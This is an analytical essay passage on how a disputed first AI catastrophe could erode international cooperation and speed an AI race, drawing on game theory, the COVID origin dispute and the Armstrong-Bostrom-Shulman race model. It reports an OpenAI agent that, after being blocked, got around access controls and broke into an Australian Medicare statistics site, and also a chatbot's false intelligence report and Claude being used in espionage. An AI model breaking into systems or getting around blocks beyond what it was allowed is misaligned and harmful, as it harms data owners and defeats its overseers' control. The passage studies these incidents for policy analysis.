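odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the suspicion were true than if it were false. Suppose a hostile government starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that its rival caused a blackout, while a neutral government thinks it 5 per cent likely. Investigators then find a clue that is twice as likely if the rival did it, such as notes in the rival's language. The hostile government's estimate rises to 67 per cent and the neutral one's to just under 10. If the evidence were a thousand times likelier if the rival were guilty, as a complete and authentic set of logs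 might be, both estimates would be above 98 per cent. Laboratories and intelligence services are least willing to release the kind of evidence that could end the argument.

Accusers are likely to read too much into a government's refusal to open its laboratories to inspectors. Suppose a guilty government would refuse 95 per cent of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 80 per cent of the time to protect its secrets. An accuser who was 50 per cent sure of a government's guilt should then be only about 54 per cent sure after it refuses. But the accuser can easily present the refusal to the public as a confession. The accuser may be hiding evidence too, because its best proof could come from a spy or an intercepted message that it cannot publish without losing the source. It would then be asking other governments to believe the accusation without seeing that proof.

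Domestic politics can make these disagreements harder to resolve. A leader who admits that local regulators failed to check a locally built system can expect resignations and lawsuits. Blaming foreigners is politically safer at first, and the evidence may not arrive until after the next election. Withdrawing the accusation later would be embarrassing. But leaders who want a trade deal with the suspected country or rely on its AI services have a reason not to accuse it, so a public accusation is likely but not certain.

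Agreements that rest on good faith would suffer first, since a government that doubts its partner's word has no other assurance of compliance. Inspection agreements could also stall if the accuser demanded access to laboratories before talking further and the accused suspected an attempt to steal its technology. Such agreements are already hard to reach. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the parameters of a trained model) and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by treaty. This limits how much existing cooperation a first catastrophe could destroy, so most of the added risk would come from losing agreements that the two countries might otherwise have reached later.

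### False alarms in a repeated game

Game theorists model relationships like this as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit dangerous AI work. In each round, each either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. All the numbers in this example are invented.

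In a single round, a state scores higher by cheating, whatever the other side does. Over many rounds, it can score higher by complying, because a cheater gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round in which cooperation has broken down. The harshest strategy, which game theorists call the grim trigger, is to comply until the other side appears to cheat and then never cooperate again.

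The grim trigger deters cheating very well as long as nobody makes mistakes. Now suppose that both governments always comply, but that in each round there is a probability e of a false alarm, such as an accident that looks like sabotage. The probability that cooperation survives t rounds is

(1 − e)ᵗ

Even if neither government ever cheats, cooperation has an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds when the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, but only a 20 per cent chance when the rate is 15 per cent. A disaster of unclear origin could raise the false-alarm rate, because officials who had missed one threat might start treating every odd event as another.

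More forgiving strategies change the result a great deal. One option is to suspend cooperation for k rounds and then resume it. On average there are 1/e cooperative rounds between suspensions, so the long-run share of cooperative rounds is 1/(1 + ke). Another option is to act only if a second, independent check also raises the alarm. If both checks have the same error rate, the chance that both are wrong in a given round is e².

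| Response to an apparent violation | Result if e = 2% | Result if e = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| End cooperation for good | 82% chance of surviving ten rounds | 20% chance |
| End it for good only if a second check agrees | 99.6% chance of surviving ten rounds | 80% chance |
| Suspend it for three rounds | 94% of rounds are cooperative | 69% of rounds |

Under "tit for tat", where each side copies the other's last move, one false alarm starts a feud between two governments. The first punishes the second, the second punishes the first, and this continues until another mistake happens to end it. If each government instead overlooks one apparent violation in three, a false alarm leads to only two acts of retaliation on average.

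Forgiveness can make real cheating more attractive. If each check catches 70 per cent of violations, both checks catch the same violation only 49 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each government values a point in the next round at 90 per cent of a point now. A two-round suspension then takes 3.4 points from a cheater who is caught, which is an expected loss of 1.7 points after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. Cheating gains 2 points, so this suspension does not deter it. A three-round suspension does, because the expected loss rises to 2.4 points. Worse detection therefore requires longer punishments, which make false alarms more harmful. Poor attribution does harm both by hiding real violations and by producing imaginary ones.

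All of this assumes that a government can recover from being cheated once. If officials believed that a single secret AI project could give the other side a permanent advantage, being able to punish cheating later would not reassure them, and they would have little reason to forgive it.

### COVID-19 as a case of disputed origin

The COVID-19 pandemic is the main recent example of a worldwide disaster whose cause powerful states disputed. The first known cases appeared in China in 2019. Whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped in a laboratory accident is still contested. By March 2020 President Donald Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US army might have brought it to Wuhan. In April the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the virus's origin, which Chinese officials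 treated as a hostile act. In May China put tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because Australian exporters were selling it too cheaply.

The death toll from Covid-19 did not force governments to cooperate. Officials recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Even the lowest estimate is well above the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic give as a clear case of a global catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that disputed attribution, politicised expertise and scattered blame kept governments from seeing the pandemic as a shared threat. They consider disasters with contested origins among the least likely to produce lasting international rules.

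Unequal access to vaccines gave poorer countries a separate reason for distrust. COVAX was an international scheme to distribute vaccines fairly, but wealthy governments secured a disproportionate share of the supply for their own populations, and the scheme also suffered from poor coordination and supply chain failures. The dispute over the virus's origin does little to explain this unequal access, because governments would have faced pressure to vaccinate their own voters first even if everyone had agreed on the origin.

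Some cooperation continued. In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. It is legally binding, but the United States is not part of it and the WHO cannot directly enforce it. Negotiators also postponed settling the rules for sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, provisions on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding are missing or non-binding.

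Scientists cooperated much better than diplomats. They shared genetic data on the virus almost as it came in, formed large research partnerships and developed vaccines at record speed. One likely reason is that a laboratory with its own sample can check a published genetic sequence, so it does not have to trust the government of the country that published it. Researchers can similarly test a reported flaw in an open-weight model, but they cannot test one in a secret model unless its developer gives them access.

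COVID-19 is weaker evidence that the dispute over blame caused the failures of cooperation. Before the pandemic, relations between the United States and China were already poor and the WHO was already weak. Both problems would have hindered a joint response even if the virus's origin had been known. The pandemic still shows that a disaster can kill millions of people and affect almost every country without creating enough common interest to overcome such problems.

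### The Medicare breach of 2026

A small incident in Australia shows how slowly facts about an AI failure can reach a government. In June 2026, an agent built by the American company OpenAI broke into a website of medical spending statistics run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance system Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

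OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to look into medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September the team emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message the next day, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

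News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it wrote to Services Australia. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Deliberate secrecy can't explain the whole delay, because OpenAI may not have known about the breach for part of that time.

The harm was slight, but suspicion of a foreign government arose at once. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles stressed that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese describes how the agent got around the blocks it met, and a journalist then asks whether the AI did this by itself or whether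 "a state actor" was behind it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted blame for its part and apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Days later it disclosed another intrusion. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) describes this disclosure as one in a series.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown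 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Australia still supported international cooperation after the breach. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reports that the day after the breach became public, Albanese urged other countries at the United Nations to put aside their differences and tackle problems such as AI together. But cooperation was easy to maintain in this case, because Australia and the United States are allies, the damage was minor and the company admitted what its agent had done. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory had shut down American hospitals, 83 days of silence from the developer would have looked very much like a cover-up.

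### Hotlines and inspections between distrustful states

Supporters of arms control can fairly answer much of this argument by noting that verification exists for parties that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when each had many reasons to doubt the other. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar back-channels for AI, along with direct links between technical experts and draft agreements that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after its September 2026 summit with China follows the same idea.

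The repeated game supports this reply. A second, independent check cuts the false-alarm rate from 15 per cent to 2.25 per cent, even if the two governments dislike each other. A hotline gives the accused state a chance to explain before the accuser's leaders commit themselves in public.

But a hotline is only useful if the official who answers it can find out what happened. If Australian officials had discovered the Medicare breach in July and called Washington, the US government might have had nothing to tell them, because OpenAI may not yet have found the incident in its own records. For a hotline between states to be useful, companies therefore need to report incidents promptly to their own governments.

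AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but an engineer can copy a model in secret, and much of the evidence about its behaviour is in the weights and training records that developers most want to protect. One possible partial solution is for a laboratory to give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day. After an incident, inspectors could use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered the logs since they were recorded. This would remove one reason to reject the logs, although it would not prove that they were complete.

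Inspections also work only as long as both sides consent to them. The United States and Russia, though adversaries, carried out on-site inspections for years under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. They paused the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

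Governments can also build such arrangements after a frightening event, as they did with the Moscow–Washington hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. But in 1962 American leaders had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and both governments knew who had put them there. After the blackout, governments might have to negotiate while still disagreeing about who caused it.

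## How conflict makes the competition to build AI less careful

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued that a disaster could lead to war, and war to hurried AI development, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). By his reasoning, two governments that had stopped trusting each other after the week-long blackout probably wouldn't build AI slowly and carefully, though in principle they still could.

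### From disaster to war to hurried AI

Tomasik set aside the chance that a disaster would kill everyone and asked how it would change the survivors' politics. The disasters he considered included engineered diseases, nuclear war and financial collapse. AI entered his reasoning only at the end, as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The same reasoning can start from a disaster that AI causes.

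Tomasik thought that dislocation, the social disorder that follows mass damage, would make war more likely. War brings heavy public spending on new technology, makes leaders willing to take risks to get the technology first, and leaves the two sides too hostile to cooperate. Tomasik expected governments to build AGI or at least control it, because he doubted that any military would let private firms pursue something so dangerous without restraint. Governments in conflict would race to build whatever crude system worked, while those on better terms might agree on a cautious design that took account of many people's values.

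He guessed that the hurried future could be 10 to 1,000 per cent worse than the cautious one, a range too wide to add much to the argument. He also estimated a more than one-in-three chance that people's present choices could determine which of the two happens.

Tomasik wrote partly for negative utilitarians, who think that reducing suffering matters above all else. In a note added in 2015, he was less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would serve their goal, because some catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, might end humanity before it could spread suffering into space. But he did not withdraw the claim that war would make AI development more reckless.

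The step from dislocation to war has the least support. Tomasik cited a 2008 survey in which the median expert gave a natural pandemic a 5 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people and a 0.05 per cent chance of causing extinction. Those figures suggest that survivable disasters are far more likely than unsurvivable ones, but they are not evidence about whether wars would follow.

Past catastrophes have only sometimes led to war. The Great Depression contributed to war by helping to bring the Nazis to power in Germany and strengthening the militarists in Japan. The Spanish flu killed tens of millions of people without setting off a war between great powers, and COVID-19, which killed fewer, did not set one off either. An AI disaster might lead to war more directly than a slump or a disease, because one government could accuse another, perhaps wrongly, of having caused it.

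### Nuclear weapons programmes as evidence

For the later steps, Tomasik relied on the history of the atomic bomb. He listed the American and German programmes of the Second World War, the Soviet, Chinese, British and French ones of the Cold War, and those of India, Pakistan and Israel, which he linked to conflict with their neighbours. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars.

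The Manhattan Project fits his argument best. It took less than three years from General Leslie Groves's appointment in September 1942 to the first test in July 1945. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Allied intelligence officers had learned, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience.

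Even so, the project's physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded before the test that it could not. A wartime programme can evidently still check for a danger that would kill everyone, including its own staff. But the calculation took little work and did not delay the bomb. Nobody knows what Groves would have done if a proper answer had required another year.

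The other programmes support Tomasik less well. India lost a border war to China in 1962 but did not test a nuclear device until 1974. Pakistan's leaders decided to pursue a bomb soon after India defeated the country in 1971, and tested one in 1998. Conflict gave both countries a motive, but neither could spend as much as the United States had, so neither built a bomb quickly. Britain and France built their bombs partly for prestige and partly to depend less on the United States, their ally.

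Tomasik also chose his cases by their outcome, listing states that built the bomb or tried to. A fair test would include countries that fought wars and did not build one. Egypt fought Israel four times between 1948 and 1973 and never built a nuclear weapon. South Korea, which had survived an invasion, started a secret programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure. Conflict therefore seems to be a common reason for starting a weapons programme, but it is far from enough to produce a weapon, and a powerful ally can sometimes stop the work. A country whose AI programme worried its allies might respond to similar pressure, but the United States and China have no ally powerful enough to apply it.

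### Sputnik

The Space Race began in earnest without a war or a disaster, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Sputnik was an 84-kilogram sphere that did little except transmit a radio signal. But a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind.

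Within a year, Congress had created the space agency NASA and voted large sums for teaching science and languages, and the Defense Department had set up an agency for advanced research. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin was hurrying to test a new Soviet missile before the anniversary of the 1917 revolution, so he kept technicians working around it after they had loaded the fuel. An engine fired on the launch pad, and the explosion killed Nedelin and dozens of others, perhaps more than a hundred. The Soviet government hid the cause until 1989.

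Sputnik suggests that a race can start without a war, which weakens Tomasik's argument in one respect. But it also makes a race after a first catastrophe easier to imagine. Generals would learn from the blackout that an AI system can disable a country's power supply, and some would want one. If they believed that a rival had built the first, they might also believe that they were behind. A disaster could therefore start a race by showing what AI can do, even if it caused too little damage to produce the dislocation Tomasik had in mind.

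Sputnik had such a large effect partly because the Cold War was already ten years old. Both governments had announced plans for satellites in 1955, so the launch sped up an existing contest. If the two countries had been friendly, it would probably have produced congratulations and some envy.

### A model of the race

Why would a team that knows its work is dangerous still cut its precautions? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a mathematical answer. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

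score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this sense has little to do with anger, and a calm official who believed that defeat meant permanent subjection would have an enmity close to 1.

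Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since either team's AI is safe with probability s and the two kinds of success differ in value by e. Against this gain, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and now runs an extra risk of ε each time it does. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance:

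s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or 1 − μ/(e × n). If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

The paper repeats the exercise for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give the following risks when μ is 1, which means that a team with no ability and no precautions would tie with the ablest possible team taking every precaution:

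| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column, and so does going from two teams to five. In the earlier worked example, each extra project added risk because it was one more that could fail. Here only the winner's precautions matter, and extra teams raise the risk by making everyone less careful.

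Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because this knowledge can give them reasons to take risks. A team that knows it is weak skips precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead.

As an exception to the general pattern, extra teams can make the race slightly safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

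### What a first catastrophe would change in the model

A first catastrophe would affect enmity most directly. If it left two moderately hostile programmes (0.5) thoroughly hostile (1), the risk would rise from zero to 50 per cent in the first column, and by 11 and 25 percentage points in the other two. The first jump is so large partly because 0.5 is exactly the level of enmity at which full precautions stop being in two teams' interest. If three more governments then started programmes, the risk would reach at least 80 per cent whatever the teams knew.

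Enmity could also fall, because the model measures it relative to how bad an AI disaster would be. Suppose the blackout made leaders see the gap between a safe victory and an AI disaster as twice as large as before. The same dislike of losing to a rival would then count for half as much, and an enmity of 1 would become 0.5. If their dislike of losing to a rival also doubled, enmity would stay at 1. Enmity would rise only if this dislike grew faster than the fear of an AI disaster, and a public argument over blame would increase the dislike.

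The number of teams could also rise or fall. Frightened governments might start new programmes, or they might merge their countries' laboratories into one, which Armstrong and colleagues would prefer.

Secrecy after a disaster would push teams from knowing everyone's capability towards knowing only their own. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, this raises the risk from 42 to 56 per cent. At an enmity of 1, it makes no difference when μ is 1 and lowers the risk from 42 to 33 per cent when μ is 2. So the model gives no general reason to fear secrecy about capabilities. However, the paper notes that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which teams need in order to agree to slow down together.

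The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers and the model includes no inspectors, treaties or second attempts. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but an unreliable system can delay the project that built it. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size, because it requires only that teams dislike losing and can go faster by taking risks.

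### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had almost led to a military confrontation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

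*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds, from CNN's account, that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, so the mistake reached other officers in a format they were used to trusting. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

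All of this comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, two of whom described the preparations to board. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's request for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately answer one either. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The account is detailed and plausible, but no government has confirmed it.

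One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction, which goes well beyond the evidence. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a stand-off lasting weeks, China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none. The Chinese government was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding without consent, during a war and against a China much stronger than it was in 1993, would have been more dangerous than that inspection, but how much more is a guess.

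Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before chatbots, as the Yinhe affair shows. AI seems to have produced the error faster and in a more convincing format. The analyst may have skipped checks because of the war, which would fit Tomasik's claim that war makes people tolerate risk, but CNN's account doesn't establish this. The pressure to adopt AI began before the war. Schuler reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a plan for an "AI-first" military in January, and that American forces still had no single standard for verifying what their AI systems produced.

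After a first catastrophe, officers who already suspected China of causing the blackout would be less likely to double-check such a report. A mistaken boarding could then start the war that Tomasik feared, and that war could lead to the AI race.

### Whether racing is dangerous

The argument so far depends on a faster and more hostile race being more dangerous. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about whether it is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

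Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that moving faster towards AGI could make war less likely. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, but both it and its neighbour end up less safe because the neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and intentions, and they stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects similar uncertainty to make the years before AGI dangerous, so she would like them to be short. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, to learn how a rival would probably interpret a blockade or sanctions.

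Kreps recommends speed on the condition that governments can follow one another's progress, for instance through published test results and the size of data centres. She accepts that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. If a disputed AI disaster drove AI development into secret programmes, governments would move fast without the openness that is supposed to make speed safe.

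Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period long and worth shortening. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. AI progress during 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period is only a few years long, there is less to gain from shortening it.

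Kreps wants governments to know more about each other's AI, while Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest in their model of an AI race. These claims are compatible, because Kreps is worried about a war that starts from a misjudgement, and the race model is about an accident in the winner's laboratory. Better information could reduce the risk of war but raise the risk of an accident. When enmity is moderate, though, teams in the model that already know their own capability, as real laboratories more or less do, are safer if they also know everyone else's. Openness therefore looks most useful before a disaster has made relations more hostile.

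Brundage argues that haste is the danger, and cites evidence from companies. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier developers had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage concedes that better procedures explain some of this change. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. This closely resembles the behaviour in the race model, even though it appeared in peacetime and between firms whose disputes are mild compared with those between hostile states.

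Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. That reply has some force for technical problems but much less for treaties, laws and emergency plans, which take about as long to negotiate however good the models are.

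Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the race as a single round of a game similar to the earlier one about complying and cheating. They give each state 1 point if both race, rather than the 2 that supporters of racing would give, because of the added dangers. A state that holds back while its rival races still gets nothing, so racing remains the better choice. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state can use deterrence and offers of cooperation to influence whether its rival races.

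A first catastrophe would undermine this claim. An offer of restraint from a government suspected of causing the blackout might look like a trick to gain time. But the catastrophe could also change the numbers in favor of restraint. If leaders came to believe that a mutual race was worse than losing (below zero in the game), a state that expected its rival to race would do better to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, though they leave this out of their numbers.

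Even without a disaster, some government advisers want to race to build AI. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Such proposals currently face opposition from officials who want safeguards or cheaper priorities, but fewer people would oppose them in the months after a catastrophe.

### Wars that slow AI and wars that build institutions

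A war between the United States and China might slow technology down, contrary to the assumption in Tomasik's argument that war speeds it up. Brundage notes that most of the world's advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Fighting around Taiwan could stop production at TSMC for years. Armies could also attack data centres, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a strike to halt work there almost at once.

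The Second World War sped up nuclear research in some countries and slowed it in others. It produced the Manhattan Project in the United States, which was rich and out of reach of enemy bombers. But it left Germany short of the heavy water that its scientists needed, after Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant that made it. The Soviet Union, fighting for survival, kept its bomb programme small until August 1945 and expanded it enormously after Hiroshima.

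A halt in chip production would slow AI considerably. If the stock of AI chips would otherwise have doubled every year, a three-year halt would leave developers with an eighth of the computing power they would have had. They would keep the chips they already owned, and better software would make up part of the loss. The shortage would also shut out smaller developers. In the race model, cutting the number of teams from five to two while doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent if nobody knows the teams' capabilities, and barely changes it if everyone knows them all. On those numbers, a war that wrecked the chip industry would raise the risk from AI less than a quarrel that left the industry intact.

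This objection applies to a large war in East Asia or to direct attacks on data centres, but not to a cold war, in which governments spend heavily and distrust one another while chip factories keep running. A delay also helps only if engineers spend the extra years on safety. With fewer chips, they could instead cut precautions to get more out of each one, and hostile governments would push them to do so.

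The other objection is that great wars have led governments to build international institutions, such as the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Tomasik considered this possibility himself and compared it to an inoculation, in which a limited harm protects against a greater one. He thought the opposite effect was usually stronger, because wars create grievances that lead to more wars. Like Colin Rust, he traced the Second World War to the First.

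The early history of nuclear weapons supports his doubts about the kind of cooperation AI would need. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. The United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The war that led countries to create the UN had also produced the weapon and the rivalry that made the negotiations fail.

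Timing is another difficulty. The victors set up the League of Nations and the United Nations at the end of long wars, when they could largely dictate the terms. Two nuclear-armed states might end a war without a victor, or stay hostile for decades without going to war. If they were racing to build AI in the meantime, the race could be over before any peace conference.

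## How weakened governments and emergency measures leave AI projects unchecked

Even if a first catastrophe caused no war or serious dispute between governments, it could leave them supervising AI less than before. After a week-long blackout, for example, officials who had been keeping hospitals open would spend the next year on repairs, compensation and inquiries, while AI developers with undamaged data centres would resume work as soon as the power returned.

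### Oversight that stops while AI work continues

Overseeing AI takes money, specialist staff and ministers' attention, which are all scarce after a disaster. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires AI developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. After a large blackout, the office would be busiest just when reports of further AI failures would matter most.

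A severe pandemic, perhaps one that someone started with AI's help, could have a more lasting effect of this kind. Ministries and hospitals might struggle for years with illness, absent staff and debt. AI development would probably suffer less, because a data centre needs few people on site and most AI researchers can work from home. It would suffer less still if AI did most of the research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, notes that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Governments that returned to AI policy after three years of emergency might be too late to regulate AI effectively.

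COVID-19 had a mild version of this effect. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration postponed most inspections of foreign drug factories and routine inspections of domestic ones. The Environmental Protection Agency said it did not expect to penalise companies that missed routine monitoring because of the pandemic. Meanwhile the London AI company DeepMind worked through the lockdowns, and in November 2020 it presented AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

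Some inspectors did keep working in 2020. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, chartered aircraft for the first time because its staff could no longer rely on commercial flights. But the agency had decades of experience, a secure legal mandate and member states that regarded its inspections as essential, and no AI regulator yet has all three.

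Oversight can also stay weak after the emergency ends. Suppose developers produce 12 important models a year and a regulator has enough staff to examine 15. The government then moves two-thirds of the staff to disaster relief for two years. The regulator can examine only five models a year during that time, so 14 go unexamined. When the staff return, they have time for just three extra models a year and need almost five years to clear the backlog. They could skip models that developers had since withdrawn, but skipping open-weight models would be unsafe because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

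### Emergency spending on AI defences

After the blackout, every affected government would want to prevent another attack, and more capable AI might look like the best way to do it. AI companies already make this argument. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used its model Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the hackers made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

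Anthropic then asked why it should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse in this way, and answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the attack.

Defensive acceleration is the strategy of investing heavily in protective technology to counter dangerous technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about it, arguing that some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. Both work at MIRI, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The strategy works only if defences arrive quickly and are good enough in every important field. Barnett and Scher think strict controls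 on the supply of dangerous materials could improve its chances, but these controls would need far more government involvement than there is now.

Anthropic's argument is strongest in computer security, because a software company that finds a flaw can fix it once for all its users. But the users still have to receive the fix. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Power companies would be even slower to protect themselves, since some run decades-old control systems that they can rarely switch off for an update.

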